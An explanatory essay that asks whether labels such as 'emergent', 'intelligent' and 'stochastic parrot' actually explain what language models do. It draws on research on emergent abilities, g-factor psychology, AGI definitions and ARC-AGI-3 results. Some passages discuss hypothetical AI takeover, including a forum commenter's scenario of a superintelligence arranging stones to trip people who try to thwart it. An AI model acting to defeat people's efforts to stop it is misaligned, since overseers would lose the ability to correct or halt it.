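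Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag who takes the items worth most for the space they need. A small model reduces its loss more by learning common patterns from the web than by memorising rare biographies. As the model gets larger, learning more of these patterns helps less and less, until memorising biographies becomes the better use of its capacity. From this they calculate that a model twice as large should start learning facts slightly less than half as common, which other researchers can test on models of other sizes.

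An ability may also appear late because it requires several steps. If a task needs five skills and a model has an 80% chance of using each one correctly, it will complete the task only 33% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for five tokens, but here a more generous scoring rule wouldn't help someone who needs the task done. Wei and colleagues also suggest that a calculation with many steps may need a network with at least a similar number of layers.

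*Percolation theory*, the mathematics of how separate links join up, offers another possible explanation. If we build roads between random pairs of towns, we at first get many small groups of connected towns. Once each town has, on average, more than about one road leading to it, a large group forms quickly, even if we keep building at the same rate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to language models trained on an artificial language. An ability that depends on many learned connections could appear suddenly in the same way, even though the model learns each connection gradually.

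Wu and Lo (2024) explain the flat part of the curve, where larger models don't seem to improve. They sorted exam questions by difficulty and found that, at first, larger models did better on easy questions and worse on hard ones. If half the questions are easy, and scores on them rise from 30% to 40% while scores on the hard ones fall from 20% to 10%, the average stays at 25%. It starts to rise only when the trend for hard questions reverses. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when overall scores would start rising sharply, and their predictions were more accurate than those from the usual method of fitting one S-shaped curve. But they studied mainly multiple-choice questions, and they needed past results to sort the questions by difficulty.

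Each of these explanations could be right for different abilities. They also make size less important than the original definition implies. Wei and colleagues themselves list 14 tasks on which a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while older models with 137 and 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training text and design changes may explain the difference.

### A stricter standard

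Krakauer and colleagues think this whole debate is about the wrong thing. In complexity science, they argue, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a few coarse-grained variables are enough to predict its behaviour. They give five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general type leads to a new internal organisation that we can describe briefly.
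2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly when some quantity passes a critical value, and its new organisation allows a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms a compressed representation of something and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent many different patterns.
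5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that the system acquired for one task help it with different ones.

A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules, even though nothing has to change abruptly. And a program may not work at all until the programmer adds the last loop, then work perfectly, but we wouldn't call that jump in performance emergence.

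Surprise is no better a test, because it depends on what we expected. Krakauer and colleagues point out that written language may already contain a fairly complete description of the world, or of how people reason. The more of this a model's training text contains, the less surprising it is that the model acquires the corresponding abilities. They also question the comparison with phase transitions. Physicists can change a magnet's temperature and leave everything else alone, but increasing a model's "scale" may mean adding billions of parameters, a great deal of text, or both.

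They then distinguish two types of emergence. In *knowledge-out* emergence, complex behaviour arises from many simple, similar parts. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody arranged its atoms for that purpose. In *knowledge-in* emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model takes in knowledge from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, so it may have built an impressive ability piece by piece.

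For this reason, Krakauer and colleagues don't accept good test results as evidence of emergence in a language model. They want researchers to find coarse-grained variables inside the model and show that these predict its behaviour without the details of individual parameters. They find some cases promising, such as a model trained on moves in the board game Othello that seems to represent the board, but consider the evidence incomplete.

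If they are right, the arguments about scoring rules don't settle whether an ability is emergent. Schaeffer claimed more than his results could show when he told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that nobody had evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". A model's test scores can improve smoothly even when its internal workings change in a major way.

Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in the latest version of their survey. They ask whether researchers have found a simple internal mechanism for an ability, whether interfering with that mechanism changes the model's behaviour, and whether the mechanism explains the ability without reference to individual parameters. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, most of which have not been tested this way.

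Yang and colleagues (2025) offer one of the best candidates for an explanation of an emergent ability, and it tells us much more than that large models have the ability and small ones don't. They studied how models continue patterns such as ABA or ABB. They found that some components in the early layers replace the actual words with abstract symbols like A and B, components in the middle layers predict the next symbol, and later ones turn it back into a word. The researchers could read off the correct symbol more than 98% of the time, even for words they had not used to develop their method. They found this mechanism in three families of models, but four versions of the older and smaller GPT-2 lacked a reliable form of the first stage and did badly on the task.

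Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent *capability* from emergent *intelligence*. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't notice a similarity between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists can do this, as when they use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues call this "more with less" and think language models do "more with more", using a vast number of parameters and a lot of energy. In their view, language models have at best shown emergent capability.

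They also compare how humans and monkeys learn which symbols go together in different contexts. Both can learn this by trial and error, and similar patterns of activity form in their brains, but a person who is told the rule can form the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of learning from instructions in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious candidate, and the abstract symbols that Yang and colleagues found do form in response to the prompt. It is less clear what evidence could count against their demand for efficiency, because their definition of intelligence includes economy. A model that solved every problem a mathematician could, but used far more energy, would still fall short of it.

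### Whether the label stopped research

Someone who asks why a large model can add and is told that addition is an emergent ability learns only that smaller models can't. Used this way, the label is a dormitive explanation. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that there were "few compelling explanations" for emergent abilities and called for research into how and why they occur. They suggested experiments, such as building an artificial task out of several smaller ones and measuring how performance on each smaller task improves.

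Other researchers took up the question. Krakauer and colleagues count about 100 papers in the survey by Berti and colleagues, and several of those papers found something experimenters can measure or change. We can't know how much of this work would have happened without the label "emergence", but the label gave people a definite claim to attack. Schaeffer and colleagues could hardly have written their paper against the vaguer idea that large models are surprising.

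The label "emergent" may have done more harm by making size seem like an explanation. The developers of GPT-3 thought its design or training task might explain why it failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues report that a much larger model of the same general design later passed it. They were right to report this, but a reader could conclude that every failure means the model is too small, and never ask what the larger model had learned.

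Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, comes closest to using emergence as a final answer, though he still wants researchers to study how networks change internally during training. He thinks the debates about scoring, loss and in-context learning miss the real nature of these abilities, and he describes emergent phenomena in general as "brute empirical facts". He attributes the abilities to neural networks being complex, nonlinear systems in which tiny changes can have large effects. One study he cites found that changing a single parameter by about one part in ten billion at the start of training can matter as much as starting again with new random values. But a network that can't add is also nonlinear and sensitive, so this doesn't explain why another network can.

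The word "mirage" can stop people from asking questions just as easily. Someone who hears that the jump in addition scores came from the scoring rule may forget to ask how a model trained only to predict text gets 93% of the digits right.

For people who manage the risks of AI, the lack of good forecasts matters more than the word "emergence". The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 treats the unpredictable appearance of new capabilities as one of the technical difficulties in managing those risks. A developer can't predict whether the next model will have a dangerous ability by calling the ability emergent, but could learn something by measuring the steps that lead up to it in smaller models.

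## Intelligence and general intelligence as explanations

In *Semantic Stopsigns*, Yudkowsky admits that "intelligence" was once a stopsign for him. He doesn't say how, but a reader suggested how it might become one for anyone. Whenever a machine learns to do something that seemed to need a mind, such as playing strong chess, people stop counting that ability as intelligence. The reader concluded that "intelligent" is a label for behaviour whose mechanism nobody has found yet. On this reading, "it solved the problem because it is intelligent" means only that it solved the problem in some way we don't understand.

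### Building what nobody understands

By December 2008, Yudkowsky thought much of AI research had the same fault. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answered that the man's ignorance was a fact about the man, so it could not be what made the networks work. He compared this attitude to that of an inventor who knows that birds somehow fly but doesn't understand lift, and so can't see how something unlike a bird might fly too.

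The essay lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. They could run the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain, wait for the internet to become complex enough, store a huge number of common-sense facts, copy a brain part by part, or simulate evolution. Yudkowsky granted that the last two would eventually work, though simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not grant this about the first, which is roughly the approach that developers of language models later took.

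In *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (MinibearRex, 2012), a thread for rereading the essay, a commenter objected that people can build things they don't understand. The commenter said that machine learning routinely produces methods that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. The history of flight supports this. The Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted them. Their theory was wrong, but they could try different balloons and see which ones rose. Training a neural network is similar, because it keeps the adjustments that reduce the network's error, whether or not anyone knows what they do.

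If Yudkowsky meant that nobody would get far without a theory of intelligence, he was wrong, but some of his claims were more careful. He said that people's hopes tend to be unjustified without insight, and a person who expected in 2008 that a big enough network would hold a conversation could not have explained how. He also warned that the builder of such a system couldn't predict its behavior.

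The economist Robin Hanson commented under the essay that some systems are just "a mass of details", which a person has to master one by one. Yudkowsky answered that whether short insights exist is a separate question from how soon anybody will find them.

### Whether intelligence can be understood

Yudkowsky returned to the first question in 2025 with Nate Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that developers now "grow" AI systems and that efforts to understand intelligence stagnated for years. But they think people could still understand it, partly because scientists have often explained things that others called inexplicable, such as life.

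They also argue from regularity. Fire burns in much the same way everywhere, so there was a common process to discover, even though an ancient philosopher who couldn't predict which ember would float away first might have concluded that fire was beyond understanding. Human intelligence also looks like one process at work in many places. The same kind of brain that made stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, although skill at nuclear physics did not help our ancestors survive. If neuroscientists had found that people need a separate brain area for designing reactors, that would be a reason to doubt that any general principle exists.

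This shows that there is something to learn, but not that it is simple. English spelling is regular enough for children to learn, yet nobody can reduce it to a few rules. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no short and complete description of how ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand places in the network. They cite the chess computer Deep Blue as a machine that people fully understand, but it could only play chess, so it is weak evidence about whether a general ability can be understood as well.

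Understanding of language models is much patchier. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Language models of the time often said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the parts of one model that were most active during this mistake usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. This account identified something to change, whereas "the model isn't very intelligent" would have explained the mistake no better than "energy" explains the toy dog. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but he and Soares point out that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program.

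Researchers have also made some progress on why training works at all. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) says that we hardly understand how AI works, but he partly answers the old puzzle of why training doesn't get stuck while the error is still high. We can picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape in which height stands for error. The walker gets stuck only in a valley, where the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to go up or down, the chance that 20 independent directions all go up would be about one in a million, and a large network has billions of directions. So there is nearly always a way down until the error is already low. This helps explain how a network can learn, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned.

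### Cheetahs and generals

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the LessWrong user XiXiDu applies Yudkowsky's own tests to the word "intelligence". In one sample sentence, an AI takes over the world because its superhuman intelligence lets it invent nanotechnology. XiXiDu removes the reference to intelligence, leaving an AI that takes over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and finds the sentence just as informative. In other sentences, XiXiDu finds that "magic" works as well as "intelligence".

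A commenter replied that "intelligent" is like "fast". If somebody says that a cheetah won a race because it is fast, we learn that it didn't have a head start and that the other animals were trying. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Someone could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, or Lee's tactics by his brain, but people don't always need the lowest level of explanation. For example, a history of the First World War doesn't have to begin with the electrons in the assassin's head.

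We can time a cheetah when it runs alone, but another commenter could think of hardly any way to measure a general's ability except by how often he wins. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles and concludes that he is a genius. One in sixteen generals of ordinary ability would win all four by luck. If we thought beforehand that he was equally likely to be skilled or ordinary, and a skilled general always wins, the probability that he is skilled is now 16/17, or about 94%. But if only one general in a hundred is that skilled, it is about 14%.

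The first commenter suggested looking for other evidence of the general's intelligence, such as his grades at the military academy, his results in wargames and what other generals thought of his tactics. If our only evidence that he was intelligent is that he won, calling him intelligent restates that he won and doesn't explain why. With evidence from his wargames, we could have expected the victories, and the explanation could have turned out to be wrong.

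Performance in one area is useful evidence about another only if the abilities tend to occur together. The second commenter doubted that they do, since being a general and playing chess have little in common. The first replied that if you read a classic book on war to a dog, it will just wag its tail. Humans did not evolve separate parts of the brain for chess and submarine warfare, yet they beat dogs at both.

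### The g factor

Psychologists have studied for over a century whether mental abilities are correlated. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly all mental tests. Spearman proposed that every test draws on a general factor, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to that test.

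This was more than a name because it limited what the correlations between tests could be. If a vocabulary test has a correlation of 0.8 with *g* and a puzzle test has one of 0.6, and nothing else connects them, the two tests should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. With ten tests, the ten correlations with *g* have to account for all 45 correlations between pairs of tests.

But a good fit doesn't show that *g* is a single thing in the head. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent components, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 36 components, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. Spearman's theory gives the same figure if each test has a correlation of about 0.775 with *g*.

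The *mutualism model*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, needs no shared components either. It assumes that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more of a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. Suppose that each of two abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other's level, and that the natural limits vary equally and are unrelated. The two abilities will still have a correlation of

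(2 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.38.

In this model *g* summarises the results of growth and doesn't cause them.

If a common cause produces the correlations, teaching children more words shouldn't make them better at puzzles, but under mutualism it should, at least a little. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues found that young people with larger vocabularies later made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better later made greater gains in vocabulary, as the mutualism model predicts. But people who train one mental skill usually improve little at unrelated ones, so any such benefit is probably weak or slow. The explanations can also be combined.

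*g* is useful even though this is unsettled, because a person's score on one test helps to predict their scores on others. But a psychologist who says that a girl solved a puzzle because of her high *g* hasn't told us whether the cause is one general ability, many overlapping components or abilities that strengthened one another over years. Edwin Boring's 1923 definition is worse, because it makes intelligence whatever intelligence tests measure. Most psychologists recognise this as redundant, according to EBSCO's research guide. Under that definition, "she did well on the test because she is intelligent" is a dormitive explanation.

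We also cannot assume that the correlations between abilities found in people hold for machines. A person who multiplies eight-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other things, but a pocket calculator is not.

### Definitions for machines

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that doesn't depend on human tests. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

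Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
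- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores about 0.119. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one scores about 0.106, so it ranks lower under the formula even though it performs perfectly in the complex environment.

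No method can calculate K for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language. *Disentangling competence and intelligence* objects that someone who loses their legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments but hasn't become less intelligent. The formula seems to measure competence, which depends on a body as well as a mind. It also adds up an agent's successes, so a high total can't explain any of them, just as a footballer's goal tally can't explain why he scores.

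Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this feature of their own definition. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare "intelligence" with "engine", a word for anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. A rocket and a hamster's muscles both do this but have almost nothing else in common. They call something intelligent if it does the work of predicting what will happen and steering towards particular outcomes. The stock market predicts share prices and the program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, but they work very differently inside. So calling a machine intelligent doesn't explain how it succeeded, just as saying that a car has an engine doesn't explain how the car works, although it does rule out some explanations, such as the car being towed.

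In 2019 the French AI researcher François Chollet argued against defining intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough practice data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system scores higher if it needs less experience and less built-in knowledge, and if the tasks differ more from those it has practised. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar idea in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but only Beth can find a new address without directions. Saying "Beth is better at learning towns" would measure this difference, but explaining it requires mentioning the map.

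Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "Yes", but say that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, describes *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, more practically, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, such as mathematics and working memory, each worth 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. That zero is more informative than the total because developers can see from it which ability was missing. But the equal weights are a choice, and the ten abilities come from a theory that psychologists based largely on correlations among people's test scores.

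Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, classified definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. So two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

### Intelligence as a magic quantity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any human) "incoherent as usually conceptualized". People who argue about it often treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one scale can rank different kinds of mind. They think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools.

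This is a good reply to anyone who argues that an AI could do something merely because it would be so intelligent. XiXiDu's sentence about nanotechnology has this fault, since it leaves out what equipment the AI would use and how many experiments it would need. But a dog with a library and a workshop would not build a submarine, so brains matter as well as tools. "Incoherent" also seems too strong, since the claim that some future system will design better computer chips than any team of engineers has a clear meaning even if it turns out to be false.

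A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* tried to distinguish superintelligence from magic. Suppose you are trying to thwart a superintelligence and trip over a stone at the crucial moment. The commenter would expect it to have put a few stones in exactly the right places and to be able to explain why. A person might need three months to check the explanation, but would find only common sense and close observation, repeated many times. A superintelligence could do this only if the world contains useful patterns that people miss because their memories are small and their lives are short. There may be many such patterns in chemistry and few in next week's lottery numbers. The commenter also suspected that the benefits of intelligence diminish, so a prodigy who quickly learns how the world works may afterwards do little better than other well-informed people.

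Other critics of Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "normal" is the right word. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could affect society gradually at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives being able to hand over most of their big decisions to AI systems. Such a system would have a great deal of power, whatever we called it, though how much would depend partly on whether the executives could take those decisions back.

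### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer than most tests to measuring how efficiently a system learns. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. People can solve all the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% earlier in 2026.

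In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores differ mainly because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

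| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

"Because it is intelligent" can't explain the gap between the columns, since the same model produced both. What the model could remember is a much better explanation, though the adapter changes two things at once and these scores don't show which matters more. A little more reasoning doesn't always help either, since Astra did worse with the Standard harness at low reasoning effort than with none.

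Astra's notes give some idea of how it plays. It recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added the rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Researchers could test whether the notes matter by deleting some of them and seeing whether Astra plays worse. Studying the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves would be harder, because ARC Prize can't see it.

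With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve a new game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra.

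ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, so they cover only a small part of "any skill". The test also counts the actions a player takes in a game but not the player's prior experience. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words and a person encounters about a hundred million. Astra may learn a new game in fewer moves than most people but have needed vastly more prior experience to do so.

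To infer general ability from these scores, we would also need to know that models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 do well on other unfamiliar tasks. Spearman had the schoolchildren's marks in several subjects before he proposed *g*.

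## Just next-token prediction and stochastic parrot

People who doubt that a language model is intelligent often say that it is "just predicting the next token", or call it a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, so the parrot repeats scraps of what it has heard in a partly random order. Both phrases sound like accounts of what a model does when it answers a question, and both contain some truth, but they are much better supported as descriptions of a model's training than of its internal workings.

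### The parrot paper

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but making no reference to meaning.

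Some of the dangers the paper describes are unrelated to the parrot metaphor. For example, it cites an estimate that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The metaphor is relevant to another danger, that readers will assume somebody meant what a fluent text says. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because software had translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

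Bender and her colleagues also argue for the metaphor. People, they say, understand one another partly by working out what a speaker knows and intends. A language model is trained only on text, which doesn't include the experience of sharing a thought with a listener. They conclude that the output isn't based on an intention to communicate or on a model of the world or the reader's mind.

One of these conclusions can be false while another is true. A chess program keeps an accurate record of the board but has no intention to communicate it. So if researchers found a model of the world inside a language model, they would refute part of the argument, but not the part about intention.

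"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which coined the phrase, did not use it as a semantic stopsign. The paper examines why the text seems meaningful and urges researchers to focus less on leaderboards and more on how machines perform the tasks.

### Training, output and computation

"It predicts the next token" can be a claim about how developers trained a model, about the form of its output, or about what it computes before each token appears.

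As a claim about training, "just next-token prediction" is incomplete. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that most current models are also fine-tuned with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. So it is often false that a model learned only to predict text, although most of the data and computing power still go into prediction.

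As a claim about output, "just next-token prediction" is true of most chatbots but rules out very little. Suppose one machine chooses a whole reply in advance, picking "Yes, please" 60% of the time, "Yes, thanks" 10% and "No, thanks" 30%. A second machine chooses word by word. It starts with "Yes" 70% of the time, follows "Yes" with "please" six times out of seven and otherwise with "thanks", and always follows "No" with "thanks". The two machines give the same replies equally often, since 0.7 × 6/7 is 0.6, so nobody could tell from the replies which machine chose the whole reply in advance.

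This works for texts of any length, because the probability of a whole text is always a product of next-token probabilities:

P(text) = P(1st token) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × P(3rd, given the first two) × …

Any way of producing text, however thoughtful, has an equivalent that chooses one token at a time. A novelist who dictates her book also produces it word by word.

The phrase "just next-token prediction" barely describes a model's computation, because very different programs predict the next token. An older kind, the n-gram model, counts how often each word follows the previous few. Borchmann (2025) notes in *Language Models Model Language* that such a program represents nothing in common between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". A modern model represents words as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, so what it learns from one sentence can help with the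 other.

Borchmann replies to the parrot charge by accepting most of it. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write and thought that frequency of use was its main organising principle. On this view, a system that learns how often people use words in various combinations has learned language itself, whether or not it understands as a person does. That makes "parrot" less of a criticism, but "it learned the frequencies" is also true of the n-gram model, which can't hold a conversation.

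### The word "just"

"It's predicting the next token" describes the model's output. Adding "just" suggests that there is nothing else worth knowing, and that suggestion needs evidence.

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson named this habit "Justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" gigantic autocomplete or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI could never take over from humanity. Aaronson, who was working part-time at OpenAI, objects that whether a machine truly thinks is a separate question from what it will be able to do. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. This is a good answer to someone who feels safe because machines don't really think, but it isn't evidence that machines do think.

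Hussain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of Justaism. In the first, critics infer from a simple training goal that the trained system must be simple too. Hussain and colleagues answer that by this reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. In the second, critics say "it's just a machine" and treat thought as human by definition. This position is consistent, but a similar definition would have kept biologists from studying emotion in animals. Hussain and colleagues exempt critics who say which ability is missing or argue that it must be missing, and they cite Bender's earlier work on form and meaning as an example.

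The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe a closely related mistake, the *redescription fallacy*, in which someone infers that a system lacks an ability because we can describe its operations in simpler, lower-level terms. A pocket calculator, for instance, can add even though it only switches transistors on and off.

Some low-level descriptions are relevant. If we opened the calculator and found only a stored list of a hundred sums and their answers, we would have good reason to say that it couldn't add, and we could predict which sums it would get wrong. But "it only switches transistors" is true of both a calculator that adds and one that looks up answers. Similarly, "it only predicts tokens" is true of a language model whether it works out an answer or recalls a stored one.

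The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader version of this argument in February 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the phrase confuses levels:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the design | Evolution, which favoured reproduction | A company that wants profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
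| What it learned to do | Carry the one in a sum | Whatever its parameters now compute |
| How the hardware does it | Activity in neurons | Arithmetic on large sets of numbers |

The pressures to have children and to predict sensations both shaped a schoolgirl's brain, but she isn't thinking about either when she does a sum. Alexander concludes that a model is a next-token predictor only at the levels where people are predictors too.

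The row about learning relies on predictive coding, an influential but unsettled theory of the brain. The argument doesn't need that theory, because the example of evolution already shows that a system needn't think about the goal that shaped it. But no comparison with evolution can show what happens inside a model instead, so Alexander needs other evidence for his claim that in humans and AIs alike, the level above the hardware looks like "good, normal thinking".

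### Two ways to debunk a mind

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two arguments against crediting language models with mental abilities. Two of the four philosophers work at Google, but readers can easily check their reasoning.

The *robustness strategy* is to check for failures on slightly altered problems. If a pupil does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the tutor's questions. Language models have failed in a similar way on an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the *mother* had died in the crash.

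Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. People also fail on altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

These replies are fair, but each is a hypothesis that needs its own test. If tokens cause the miscounting, a model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. The riddle does show that those models were matching a familiar text on that occasion, even if they could reason on others. This is the more useful of the two strategies because we can use it to decide what to try next.

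The *etiological strategy* argues from causes, such as how a model was trained or how it produces its output. One version holds that these causes make a mental explanation unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues say this works only if the mental and non-mental explanations compete and the non-mental one is better.

Explanations at different levels often don't compete. A woman's belief that it is raining and the action of her nerves and muscles can both explain why she opens her umbrella. Training a model to predict the next token also doesn't rule out reasoning, since one way to predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…" is to draw the conclusion.

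The explanations compete more directly when a model generates a report that it is in pain. A model trained on many descriptions of pain could generate that report whether or not it felt anything, so the report is weak evidence of pain. This is why Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to credit models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense but are much more cautious about consciousness.

They also doubt that next-token prediction is a better explanation than one that involves a mind, because it fits every output. Suppose we give a model a story in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and then ask where Sally will look for it. Whether the model answers "basket" or "box", it has predicted the next token. The hypothesis that the model can keep track of what other people believe is easier to prove wrong, because it implies that the model will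 pass other tests of this kind.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a critic who expects small changes to the story to confuse the model is relying on more than the fact that it was trained on prediction. The critic is also assuming that the model matches superficial patterns. The same training could have produced a model with a general grasp of false beliefs.

Another version of the etiological strategy is to rule out any mental explanation because of the model's history. Bender and colleagues, for example, argue that a model can't represent its reader's mind because it never shared thoughts with a listener. But a model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write or earns it better ratings from them during fine-tuning. We need experiments to find out whether it has.

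### What the training task does predict

Grzankowski and colleagues are right about the bare phrase, but they go too far if they mean that nobody can derive a prediction from the training task. Thomas McCoy and colleagues derived one in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where that probability shouldn't matter.

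Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. If every letter has moved three places along the alphabet, we decode the message by moving each one back. This rule works as well for unrelated words as for a proverb. McCoy and colleagues found that models decoded messages more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence.

We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose a model has narrowed a word in the message down to two candidates, and its imperfect decoding favours the right one by 4 to 1. If it combines this evidence with how common each candidate is in such a sentence, it multiplies the odds:

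| The right word, compared with its rival, is | Final odds | Probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as common | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| Equally common | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One tenth as common | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

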